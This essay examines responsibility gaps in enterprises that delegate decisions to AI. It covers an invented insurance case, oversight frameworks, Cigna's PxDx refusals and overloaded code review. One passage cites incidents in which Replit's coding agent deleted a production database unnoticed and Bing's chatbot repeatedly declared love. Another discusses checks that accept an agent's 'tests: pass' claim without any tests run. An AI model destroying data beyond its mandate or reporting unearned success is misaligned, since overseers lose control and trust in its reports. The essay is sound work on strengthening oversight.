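# Responsibility gaps when an enterprise hands a decision to AI

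## What it takes to stop a decision, and when no one can

Companies use AI systems to make decisions, or to shape them so strongly that a person only confirms the result. These decisions include whether to pay an insurance claim, grant a loan, interview a candidate or push a change to a live computer system. People usually still set the rules, approve the output and answer customer complaints, but a wrong decision can go through because none of them was in a position to stop it. In an enterprise, a responsibility gap is a decision that takes effect even though no single person or body had all three of these in time: the authority to stop it, the competence to judge it and the information about it.

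### A claim for six more days

In this invented example, a health insurer must decide how long to pay for a patient's stay in a rehabilitation centre after a hip operation. Her doctor has asked for 20 days. The insurer's AI system compares her record with those of earlier patients and projects that she will need 14.

The decision passes through five steps:

- The claims director sets the rule. Payment ends on the projected day unless a doctor at the insurer approves a longer stay.
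- The data team produces the output, here the figure 14, by running the system on the insurer's records. A software company built the system. That company is the provider, and the insurer, which uses the system to make decisions, is the deployer.
- The medical reviewer, a doctor on the insurer's staff, approves the output. A reviewer in this sense is a person without whose approval the output does not take effect.
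- The case manager carries the decision out. He writes to the patient and the centre, and he is the one who talks to them.
- The data team monitors. Every quarter it compares the projections with how long patients really stayed.

Before the insurer bought the software, the medical reviewer read the whole file, asked the case manager what the centre had told him, and decided how many days to approve. Now she opens a screen with a diagnosis, an age, the software's projection and a button. On day 3 she approves 14 days. On day 9 a physiotherapist notes that the patient, who lives alone on a third floor, cannot climb stairs. The note goes to the case manager, who has no medical training and no authority to change the number of days. Payment stops after day 14 and the patient goes home, but the patient's doctor was right about the 20 days.

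### Authority, competence, information and time

Decision authority is the recognised right to make, change or stop a particular decision. The medical reviewer has it for this claim, and so does the claims director, who may overrule her. An override replaces the system's output with a different decision, and authority depends mostly on who may override what.

Competence is the skill and knowledge to judge whether a decision is wrong and what should replace it. The case manager may well feel that 14 days is too few, but he cannot tell whether the patient needs 16 or 20, or whether she would do just as well at home with a nurse.

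Information means access to the facts of the case and to how the system reached its output, early enough to use them. An overseer can lack it even when no one is hiding anything. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for designing human oversight, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) ask whether the relevant signs are available to the overseer, whether she notices them and whether she reads them correctly. They add that monitoring gets worse when signs arrive late or are scattered across several systems. The physiotherapist's note was in the building from day 9 but never appeared on the reviewer's screen. Whether a sign is available is a matter of information, while reading it correctly is largely a matter of competence, and noticing it depends on both.

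The remaining element is the intervention window, the time between the first moment someone could notice an error and the last moment someone could prevent or undo its effect. For this patient it opens on day 9. One could argue for day 2, when the projection of 14 days could first be compared with the doctor's request for 20, but nobody could tell from the disagreement alone which estimate was wrong. The window closes when she goes home. Afterwards, the insurer could still pay for six days, which would settle the bill but not give her back an uninterrupted recovery.

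In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) include the same limit in their definition of control, which requires that people be able to act "while intervention can still alter the outcome". They argue that when nobody can reverse a decision, control exists only before the point of no return. Their paper is mainly about the laboratories that develop the most advanced AI, but they apply the same questions to any company that uses such systems in its own decisions.

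Real incidents show how much depends on having time to intervene. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly reported failures of AI agents, systems that pursue a user's goal with some degree of independence. In one case, a journalist could close the chat when Microsoft's Bing chatbot repeatedly declared its love. In another, Replit's coding agent had finished deleting a company founder's production database before he learned of it. While developing their categories, Wang and colleagues separated "no timely intervention" from failed interventions and failed handoffs, because the incidents differed in what the user could have done. Press-reported incidents cannot show how common this is inside companies, but they do show that lack of time occurs as a separate kind of failure.

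With the terms fixed, here is who holds what for the single claim.

| Role | Before the AI system | After the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Claims director | Authority | Authority |
| Medical reviewer | Authority, competence, information | Authority, competence |
| Case manager | Information (facts of the case) | Information (facts of the case) |
| Data team | Nothing on single claims | Information (how projections have erred on average) |
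| Software provider | No part in the decision | Information (how the system arrives at a figure) |

Nobody at the insurer lost a right or forgot any medicine. The only entry that shrank is the reviewer's information, and that was enough. If someone asks whether the firm has a person with authority, a person with competence and a person with information, the answer is yes each time. The test for a gap is stricter. It asks whether there is a single person or body *x*, and a moment *t* inside the intervention window, for which authority (A), competence (C) and information (I) hold together:

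$$\exists x\,\exists t\;[A(x,t)\wedge C(x,t)\wedge I(x,t)]$$

If the decision takes effect and no such *x* and *t* exist, there is a gap.

Every large organisation divides knowledge from power, but that alone does not fail the test, because people can pass information on. If the case manager forwards the note on day 10 and the reviewer reads it on day 11, she has everything she needs with three days to spare, whereas a note that reaches her on day 16 is too late. A group can also pass the test. A weekly case conference that brings the reviewer and case manager together, and has the right to change the number, closes the gap for any claim whose window is longer than a week.

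Under this test, a gap can exist even when the decision is right. If the patient had been ready to leave on day 14, the insurer would have had the same gap but no complaint, so a firm that measures its gaps by counting complaints will undercount them. There is no gap if someone had the authority, competence and information in time to stop the decision but let it through. That person is responsible for a mistake or for neglect.

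The claims director could have written a better rule a year earlier, and that may matter a great deal for who deserves blame. But setting the rule was a different decision, with its own window in which someone could have stopped it. The data team's work is also separate from the decision about this patient. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, where someone corrects a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, where someone watches many outputs and recalibrates or redesigns the system. If the data team finds at the end of the quarter that the projections tend to be too short for people who live alone, that may well help next year's patients, but the window for stopping this patient's decision closed on the day she went home.

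These gaps come at least as much from how a company sets up a system as from the system itself. Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their incidents. They find that what people can know, see, stop and undo depends on an agent's configuration, and that the same model can fail differently on the same task when the configuration changes. With the same software and the same projection, the insurer would have no gap on this claim if the approval came on day 12 and the physiotherapist's notes appeared next to the button.

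### Four conditions for effective oversight

Authority, competence and information are terms a company can check against its job descriptions and its screens. Philosophers, psychologists, lawyers and computer scientists have worked out a more demanding list. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and ask what an overseer needs in order to do that reliably. They arrive at four conditions:

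- Causal power: she can bring about a change in the relevant part of the world, for instance by stopping the system or disregarding its output.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about her situation, including what the risk is and which action would avert it.
- Self-control: she can decide for any course of action open to her and then follow through.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving other people's interests their due weight.

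An overseer is effective if and only if she meets all four conditions. How much causal power or knowledge she needs depends on the setting. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave these thresholds vague and treat effectiveness as a matter of degree.

A person can have the authority to change a decision without the causal power to do so, or the reverse. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's input by default. Suppose the medical reviewer enters 20 days, but the payment program reads only the projection and stops paying after 14. She has the recognised right to change the decision, but her entry has no effect. An engineer on the data team with access to the payment database could change the 14 to a 20, but would probably lose her job for it. The test for a gap should therefore count authority only where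 the person has a working means of using it.

Epistemic access covers both information and competence. Sterz and colleagues considered making competence a separate condition but decided against it. On their account, a competent person knows what to do and is able to do it, so competence already contributes to the other conditions. This seems right philosophically, but it is still useful for a company to separate competence from information, because either can fail without the other and each needs a different fix. The medical reviewer lacks information that a different screen could provide, while the case manager lacks competence and would need a medical degree. An overseer can be ignorant of a good deal, including much of the system's inner workings, as long as she knows enough to do her job.

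Self-control has no counterpart among authority, competence and information. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, likewise argue that an overseer's presence does not make oversight reliable, and describe "approval fatigue" in people who confirm one request after another. Whether a reviewer in that state leaves a gap depends on whose failing it is. If she missed a note on her screen because she had been up all night, she had the information and there is no gap. If the insurer designed the job so that no normal person could keep reading attentively, it is more accurate to say that she never had the information in a form she could use.

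Fitting intentions differ from the other conditions. Without them, a company can have bad oversight even after it has closed all its responsibility gaps. Suppose the reviewer has the right, the skill, the note and a clear head, but her bonus depends on short stays, and she approves 14 days. She could have stopped the decision, so there is no responsibility gap, but her oversight was worthless.

Sterz and colleagues also hold that a person is morally responsible for dealing with a risk if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control with regard to it. Effective oversight is then moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. By this test the reviewer with the bonus is responsible, but the reviewer who never saw the note is not, at least for missing what it said, even though her name is on the approval. *Don't blame me* (2026), a paper on support tools for overseers, likewise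 makes responsibility depend on a causal and an epistemic condition, and warns that unclear responsibilities can turn overseers into scapegoats.

*Meaningful human control* means keeping people able to answer for what an AI system does. The paper *Meaningful human control* (2021) requires that a person's authority never exceed her ability, and that her responsibility never exceed her authority. One of its examples is a manager who has the final say on whom to hire but merely signs off on the system's recommendations. At the insurer, the software reduced the reviewer's ability, but she kept the same authority and still signed off.

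Researchers disagree on how to classify the time a person has to stop a decision. *Meaningful human control* counts it as part of ability, and notes that an employer would have no control over an AI hiring system whose assessments arrived after the selection was over. Sterz and colleagues say time pressure reduces knowledge and, in extreme cases, causal power, as when an override is available only for a split second. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, include the time available to decide in their definition of capacity. Rosenbacke and colleagues list time separately, beside information, authority and independence. Listing it separately seems better for a company because it draws attention to a serious error that no amount of training or transparency can fix, which is scheduling a reviewer's approval before the first sign of trouble.

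The four conditions come from conceptual argument rather than experiments, and Sterz and colleagues say that tracing particular obstacles to particular conditions will sometimes take considerable empirical work. The later framework by Gaube and colleagues offers only limited independent support for them. It lists authority, skills, willingness and awareness of the situation as what an overseer needs in order to act, but it builds on the earlier paper, and Markus Langer and Kevin Baum worked on both.

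### Other things called a responsibility gap

The phrase "responsibility gap" became known through a different problem, that of machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that because neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what such a machine will do, nobody has enough control to bear responsibility for the result. One of his examples is a self-adjusting lift that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. Another is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. He rejects the idea of having an expert check each diagnosis, because nobody would need the machine if an expert were available.

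The insurer is in nearly the opposite position. It employs the expert, its software need not learn anything new after installation, and a projection of 14 days is the sort of output everybody expected. The gap comes from how the insurer has distributed rights, skills and facts among its own people. It would remain even if the software were a fixed formula printed in the provider's manual.

*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) also uses the phrase in the theory of group decisions, for outcomes for which no single member of a group is individually responsible. Naumov and Tao distinguish this from gaps that arise because an agent, often an AI system, lacks moral agency, meaning that it is not the kind of thing one can hold responsible. They place Matthias's work in that second category, although his own argument is about control. Their opening example is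 the two-person rule for launching nuclear missiles, which requires two officers to turn their keys at the same moment once the President has given the order. If one of them refuses and no missile is launched, nobody is responsible for the failure to launch in Naumov and Tao's sense, because no one person could have guaranteed a launch.

No member of such a group can settle the matter alone, even if every member is expert and fully informed. A committee of five doctors that hears the whole case on day 10 and votes for 14 days may leave a gap in this sense if no single vote could have changed the result. It leaves no gap in the enterprise sense, because the committee as a body had authority, competence and information in time. The two senses coincide when the members cannot act as a body before the window closes.

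Liability is the legal duty to pay for or remedy a harm, and it is the concept companies are most likely to confuse with moral responsibility. The two often coincide, and Matthias handles them together for most of his paper. Sterz and colleagues, however, warn against using their account of responsibility as a blueprint for law, because legal definitions vary by field and country. The insurer can owe the patient six days of treatment under her policy even if none of its employees could have stepped in, and she may have no claim against a reviewer who saw the note and ignored it. Matthias also points out that societies have long used taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. A company can therefore have a contract and an insurance policy that fully cover its liability and still send the next patient home on day 14 with no one able to stop the decision.

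## Reviewers who have the authority but not the time

In the example of the rehabilitation stay, the insurer could close the gap by showing the medical reviewer the physiotherapist's notes before she approves the number of days. That only helps if she has time to read them. If she needs 15 minutes to judge a file properly and has six hours a day for the job, she can judge 24 files a day. If the software prepares 120 files a day for her approval, she has three minutes for each. She still has the right to change every number, and she knows as much medicine as before, but she won't read most of the notes.

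### When decisions arrive faster than anyone can check them

Romanchuk and Bondar built a model of this problem for software companies, where AI agents write changes to a program and a person has to approve each change before it goes live. In their model, G is the rate at which decisions that need approval arrive. H is the rate at which a person can meaningfully verify them, which means understanding what a change does, what follows from it and what the risks are. If one proper check takes *m* minutes, the time the reviewer has for each decision is

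$$t = m\cdot\frac{H}{G}$$

For the medical reviewer, this is 15 × 24/120, or three minutes. As long as G is no larger than H, she can understand everything she approves. When G exceeds H, her checking gets worse, and Romanchuk and Bondar claim that beyond some ratio of G to H, which they call τ, it no longer works as a basis for decisions. The reviewer then relies on substitute signals that are quick to read and usually accompany a good decision, such as a message that all tests passed. Romanchuk and Bondar call this reliance "ritual review". A company cannot detect it from its records, because the same approval appears in the log whether or not the reviewer understood what she approved.

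In their definition, there is a responsibility vacuum for a decision *D* if *D* occurred and no entity *E* had both authority over it and capacity for it:

$$\text{Vacuum}(D)\Leftrightarrow \text{Occurred}(D)\wedge\forall E\;\neg[\text{Authority}(E,D)\wedge\text{Capacity}(E,D)]$$

Authority is the formal right to trigger the decision, however little its holder understands. Capacity is the ability to reconstruct, in the time available, what went into the decision, what the system did with it and how it could plausibly fail. Capacity combines competence, information and time, and the single term suits the case of an expert who has full access but runs out of time. A responsibility vacuum is nearly the same as a responsibility gap in an enterprise.

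They derive the vacuum from five conditions:

1. Decisions can arrive faster than any fixed human capacity to verify them.
2. Each approval requires a formal human action, such as a signature.
3. Nobody owns decisions at the level of the batch.
4. The organisation puts more pressure on people to be fast than to be thorough.
5. The organisation assigns authority decision by decision.

The third and fifth conditions overlap a good deal. They matter because otherwise someone could answer for a thousand approvals at once without reading each one.

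Much of this result is arithmetic. If 120 files arrive in a day and the reviewer can understand 24, at least 96 take effect without her understanding them. In general, if G files arrive and she can understand H of them, the share she doesn't understand is at least 1 − H/G. It makes more sense to apply the test for a gap to the whole day's load than to each file separately. She was free to open any given file, and so had access to the information in it, but she could open it only by leaving another closed, and she had no way of knowing which ones to pick.

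The paper offers no evidence on the rest. Romanchuk and Bondar never measure τ, and argue that they only need some such ratio to exist. The value matters a great deal to a company, though, because a reviewer might cope at twice her proper load or give up at 1.2 times. They also assert that checking collapses at the threshold instead of declining gradually. It is not obvious why a reviewer could not check 24 files carefully and approve the other 96 without checking them.

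### Do more automated checks help?

After a bad release, software companies usually add automated checks that run on every proposed change. These checks confirm that the program builds, follows style rules and passes the existing tests, but they cannot show whether the tests cover the right things or whether the change does what people wanted.

Romanchuk and Bondar argue that when reviewers are already overloaded, additional checks make the vacuum worse. Reading a row of green ticks takes much less effort than reading code, so a reviewer with little time shifts her attention to the ticks. Over time, opening the code stops being a normal part of the job. Since H depends on reviewers' contact with the code, H itself falls, even with the same number of reviewers working the same hours. (Loss of attention and skill can also happen to reviewers who have plenty of time.)

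Romanchuk and Bondar give two short pieces of code as illustrations. The first counts an agent's task as finished when the agent's output contains "COMPLETE", no tasks remain open and there have been at least two confirmations. The second accepts the work if the agent's report contains "tests: pass", whether or not any test ran. A reviewer who relies on the second check learns only that the agent wrote those words. Romanchuk and Bondar describe the examples as schematic and say that the vacuum follows from their assumptions without empirical validation.

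That may hold for the arithmetic, but the claim about added checks is a prediction about how people behave, and the paper has no data on it. A reliable check for, say, leaked passwords could instead take one item off the reviewer's list, so that she needs less time per change and H goes up. Romanchuk and Bondar concede that better automated signals may shift the threshold. The direction depends on whether the work a check saves the reviewer outweighs the attention it takes away from everything else.

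### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known case is PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), a system at the American health insurer Cigna that ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on in March 2023. Cigna drew up a list of the tests and procedures it accepts for particular illnesses. A computer compares the codes on each claim with the list and flags mismatches, and a doctor employed by Cigna signs the refusals. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that doctors signed in batches without opening patient files.

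PxDx matched codes by a fixed rule, and nothing in ProPublica's account suggests that it learned from data. Cigna adopted it more than a decade before ProPublica's report. In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". Whether PxDx learned from data or counts as an algorithm hardly matters for the model, because any machine that prepares decisions faster than people can check them raises G.

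At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, or about 78 doctors working 40-hour weeks for two months. The five-minute figure is an assumption, but even one minute per claim would take 5,000 hours. The load was also very uneven, with one medical director, Cheryl Dopke, refusing 121,000 claims in two months. A doctor working full time could examine 3,840 claims in that period at five minutes each. Dopke refused about 32 times that many, so at least 96% of her refusals must have gone out without a five-minute examination.

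Romanchuk and Bondar's conditions fit the case well. The refusal letters carried an individual doctor's name, and medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. The pressure extended to other work at Cigna. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients’ Cases Too Quickly* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, a medical director who kept finding errors in files that nurses had prepared. In one, a nurse had listed the mother as the patient when her newborn needed the epilepsy evaluation. Day says her bosses told her to work faster or risk losing her job. This is one former employee's account, but it shows that a doctor who reads the files can catch such errors.

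Cigna disputes most of this. In 2023 it called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said that PxDx existed to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also said that nobody went without care because reviews took place after treatment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing setting out both sides' positions, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says that its medical directors looked at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic claim information, and could then approve the refusal if they agreed.

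The disagreement is partly about what the doctors were supposed to decide. If they only had to decide whether a code is on the list, the computer has already checked that and a doctor can confirm the result in seconds, so H is very large. If they had to decide whether this patient needed this test, H is perhaps a dozen an hour. The patient in ProPublica's report, Nick van Terheyden, had bone pain, and his doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D. A $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay for the test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying that his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test.

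One such case does not show how often refusals made through Cigna's PxDx system were wrong, and that rate remains unknown. In May 2023 ProPublica reported on a House committee's letter to Cigna, which cited a figure of about 80% for the share of certain appeals decided in the patient's favour. Those appeals concerned requests for approval before treatment, whereas PxDx dealt with bills afterwards, and people who appeal tend to have better cases than people who do not.

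Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment. The court also found that three of the six plaintiffs had never had an insurance claim processed through PxDx. It allowed some of the other three to proceed with claims that Cigna had breached its duties towards plan members and violated California's unfair competition law.

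Cigna's insurance policies promised that a medical director would determine medical necessity, and Cigna argued that it had kept the promise because doctors used the system. The court disagreed, finding that on a plain reading of the plan, a doctor who merely presses a button to confirm an algorithm's decision has not made the promised determination. A court has to accept the plaintiffs' account as true at this stage, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors actually did. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October 2026 to approve a class of 3 million members. The two sides had earlier proposed to set a trial date only after the ruling on that request.

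### A software company that doubled its output

Cigna's documents show how fast reviews were done but contain little about the consequences. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) has better data on these, from a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, and merging makes it part of the product. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

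By the end, the 564 developers who had been active for at least three months averaged 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the figure for early 2025. He and colleagues attribute a smaller increase to AI, about 1.46 times in their preferred estimate. The company's total pull request volume grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

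| Share of pull requests with | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

These figures fit the model's arithmetic better than they fit its sudden collapse. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. She seems to have kept up her careful reviews and approved the additional work with little scrutiny. Approval without comment is weak evidence of inattention, though, because a reviewer may read a change closely and have nothing to add.

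Automated review grew while human review declined, as Romanchuk and Bondar would expect. This does not confirm their claim about added checks, because volume was also growing and the company deliberately moved review to AI. Late in the period, the company began to approve some changes automatically, without human approval. He et al. also compared AI-authored pull requests with other pull requests by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, those labelled as AI-authored were no less likely to get a human review. They drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge.

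Evidence from elsewhere is just as mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Someone other than the change's author reviewed about 80% of changes without traces of AI, and the rate for changes with such traces was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That difference disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most open-source changes made by a person together with AI closed without explicit review. By contrast, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. Both patterns could hold if reviewers skip many AI-written changes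 but argue longer about the ones they open.

### What flat revert rates can show

At the software company, the share of pull requests that developers merged fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) declined a little. These figures don't show the increase in bad code that one would expect if reviewers were approving so much code with little scrutiny.

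The merge rate is a poor measure of quality, because a more lenient reviewer merges more. The revert rate is more informative. If lax review had let through many changes that immediately broke the product, developers would have had to undo them, so He and colleagues reasonably take the flat revert rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also found that in the 7 and 14 days after merging an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

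But a revert rate does not measure how good the reviewing is. Roughly, it is a product of three shares:

$$r = e\times m\times d$$

Here *e* is the share of changes with a serious error, *m* is the share of those errors that review misses, and *d* is the share of missed errors that someone later notices and reverts. With invented figures of 10%, 30% and 50%, the revert rate is 1.5%. If AI tools cut the errors in new code to 5% while reviewers start to miss 60% of them, the rate is still 1.5%. The software is as good as before, but reviewers are now twice as likely to miss an error, and the company will find that out when the tools make more errors than usual.

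The last share can also miss problems. Developers may repair an error with a new change instead of reverting the old one, and bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, against 1.8 times for pull requests overall. He and colleagues cannot tell whether those fixes addressed old defects or new ones. They add that reverts miss slow damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain, and that the label for AI-authored changes may be skewed towards safer ones. Even a perfect record of outcomes would not show whether anyone could have stopped a bad change.

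### Decisions that nobody needs to examine one by one

Someone at Cigna or the software company could object that this asks too much of review, because many decisions are too small, too reliable or too easy to reverse to deserve an expert's time. Romanchuk and Bondar partly agree, since they limit their claim to decisions that are irreversible or have serious consequences if wrong. They include merging code, which seems too strict because developers often revert merges.

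The objection is right that individual review is expensive. Former Cigna executives told ProPublica that refusing a claim the ordinary way, with a nurse and a doctor looking at it, could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests in question. Before PxDx, Cigna often avoided this expense by paying small claims without review. PxDx also left most claims unexamined, but its wrong refusals left patients with the bill, whereas Cigna had borne the loss when it paid bad claims.

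A decision is reversible in practice only if somebody is likely to notice the error and has the means to get it corrected in time. Patients could appeal a PxDx refusal, but Cigna expected only 5% of them to do so. At that rate, no one would look again at 285,000 of 300,000 refusals.

So a company can reasonably stop examining decisions individually, but someone must then have the authority to hold back or reopen the whole batch, and must know how often its decisions are wrong. This need not take more time than ritual review. At 1.2 seconds each, Dopke's 121,000 refusals took about 40 hours. In 33 hours she could have examined a random sample of 400 at five minutes each and estimated the share of wrong refusals to within about five percentage points. Cigna did make decisions at this level. In 2014 its officials considered adding a nerve test to the list, estimated that this would mean more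 than 17,800 additional refusals and about $2.4 million in savings a year, and added it. But choosing the rule is not enough, because its errors show up only once it is applied to actual patients. He et al. similarly advise software companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review and to keep track of the code that people no longer read.

A company can test whether a lack of reviewing time leaves no one able to intervene. Let *N* be the number of decisions that need approval in a given period, *m* the time competent reviewers take per decision when they reliably catch errors planted in test cases, and *T* the total reviewing time available before the intervention windows close. If *N* × *m* is greater than *T*, and no person or body has the authority, competence and information to stop or reopen the batch within those windows, then at least *N* − *T*/*m* decisions take effect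 that no one was in a position to stop.

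## Reviewers who stop checking or lose the skill to check

Suppose the insurer in the rehabilitation example gives its medical reviewer 15 minutes for every file and puts the physiotherapist's notes next to the approval button. Over the following months she approves several hundred projections, and nearly all the ones she checks are reasonable, so she starts opening the notes only when a figure looks odd. A few years later she reads in the notes that a patient who lives alone cannot climb stairs, and she is no longer sure how many days of rehabilitation the patient needs. She always had the authority, time and information to check the projections, but she stopped checking most of them and eventually lost the skill to do it.

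### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents a simple economic model of a person who keeps the right to decide while someone else in effect makes the decisions. The paper calls the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. In the model, a principal has formal authority and a subordinate proposes a project to her. She finds out enough to pick the project that suits her best with probability *E*, and he finds out enough to pick the one that suits him best with probability *e*.

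If the principal knows which project she wants, she chooses it. If she doesn't know and he does, she approves his proposal, because a blind pick could land her with a project that does serious harm. His choice therefore prevails with probability

$$(1-E)\,e$$

If *e* is 0.95, the subordinate's choice prevails in 19% of cases when *E* is 0.8. When *E* falls to 0.2, it prevails in 76%, although nobody's formal rights have changed. Aghion and Tirole give several reasons why *E* might fall, such as the principal having too many activities to supervise. It can also fall because she no longer thinks finding out is worth the effort.

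The principal does worse in the model when an AI system replaces the subordinate. Aghion and Tirole argue that a principal can benefit from interfering little, because her subordinate then puts more work into his proposals. Checking software less doesn't improve its proposals, so the insurer loses control and gains nothing in return. The subordinate in the model also admits when he has found nothing, whereas the insurer's software prints a number of days for every patient.

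Aghion and Tirole also distinguish hard information, which the principal can verify immediately, from soft information, which is only a suggestion. With hard information, even an uninformed principal can sometimes use her formal authority by refusing to sign until the subordinate proves that his proposal is not the harmful one. A projection of 14 days with no supporting evidence is soft information. The medical reviewer could insist on proof only if the software gave her something she could verify, such as the records of the earlier patients on which the figure is based.

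### Why a better system gets less scrutiny

In this model, the principal makes less effort to find out when her subordinate is well informed and wants much the same things as she does. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, apply the idea to a person who works with an AI system. Suppose she has the final say and falls back on the system's choice when she hasn't worked out the answer herself. Let *E* again be her chance of working it out and *e* the system's chance of finding the company's best option. (Athey and colleagues use the two letters the other way round.) She then chooses her effort so that

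$$(1-\beta e)\,b = g'(E)$$

Here *b* is her gain when her preferred choice takes effect, and β is the fraction of that gain she still gets from the system's choice. The left side is the benefit of a little more effort, and the right side is its cost. As *e* rises, the benefit shrinks because the system would probably have given her an acceptable result anyway.

With the simplest cost function in the paper and *b* set to 1, the condition becomes *E* = 1 − β*e*. If β is 0.9, an invented value, and the system finds the best option half the time, she works out the answer herself in 55% of cases and the system's choice prevails in 22.5%. If the system finds it 95% of the time, those figures become 14.5% and 81%. She would work out the answer in only 5% of cases if this second system had the final say, so keeping a human in charge helps, but not much.

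The insurer's software prints a figure even when it is wrong. If it is wrong in all the remaining cases, and reviewers are equally likely to check right and wrong figures, the better system cuts the share of all files that go out wrong and unexamined from 22.5% to about 4%. Patients are much better off. But an informed reviewer used to check more than half of the wrong figures, and now checks about one in seven. A company can therefore make fewer bad decisions than before while almost nobody is in a position to stop those that remain.

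Athey and colleagues conclude from this that a company may do better with a less reliable AI system than with a more reliable one. In one worked case, where the human has the final say, the company is better off with no AI unless the system is good enough. They also describe an "antagonistic" AI, deliberately biased towards choices the employee dislikes so that she makes an effort to avoid them. These results follow from assumptions about how people respond to incentives, and the paper has no data on whether people respond that way.

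### An experiment with 181 recruiters

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested the idea on professional recruiters. He hired 181 of them through an online platform, for an hour each, to judge which of 44 job applicants had mathematical ability above a certain threshold. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so he knew the right answer for each. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

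He randomly assigned the recruiters to work with no AI or with a system that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. He told them how accurate their system was, and they practised on the first 12 applications. The results cover the other 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| System | Recruiters' accuracy | Recommendations followed | Seconds per application |
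|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | – | 20.2 |
| About 75% accurate | 75.4% | 53% | 30.2 |
| About 85% accurate | 74.4% | 74% | 18.8 |
| Perfect | 84.8% | 85% | 18.8 |

The clearest difference was that recruiters with the weaker system spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the better one. Recruiters with the better system took about as long as those with no AI at all, so the gap came from extra work by the weaker-system group rather than slacking by the other. Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, the number of times recruiters clicked to see more of an application, did not differ significantly between the two AI groups.

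The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The two groups' accuracy differed by one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). On a ten-point scale that also reflects recruiters' confidence, the group with the weaker system scored about 0.2 points higher, at the edge of statistical significance (p between 0.05 and 0.06). Dell'Acqua reports that the benefit of the weaker system came mainly from experienced recruiters.

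Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the difference in time. He also points out that the two groups' instructions differed in wording as well as in the percentage. Recruiters were told that the better system had made "a few mistakes" and the weaker one "some mistakes", so they may have reacted to the wording. If that is right, a company could get more careful reviews by describing its system more modestly, without making it worse.

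### Following a wrong output with the evidence in view

The recruiters had an incentive to save effort, but people also follow wrong outputs when the evidence against them is clearly visible. Psychologists call this automation bias. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews several medical studies of it. In some experiments, doctors reading medical images became much less accurate when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In a randomised trial, wrong advice from a language model misled physicians even though they had been trained to use AI. These are single studies, some in simulated settings, and Sánchez cautions that they don't establish how large or lasting the effect is.

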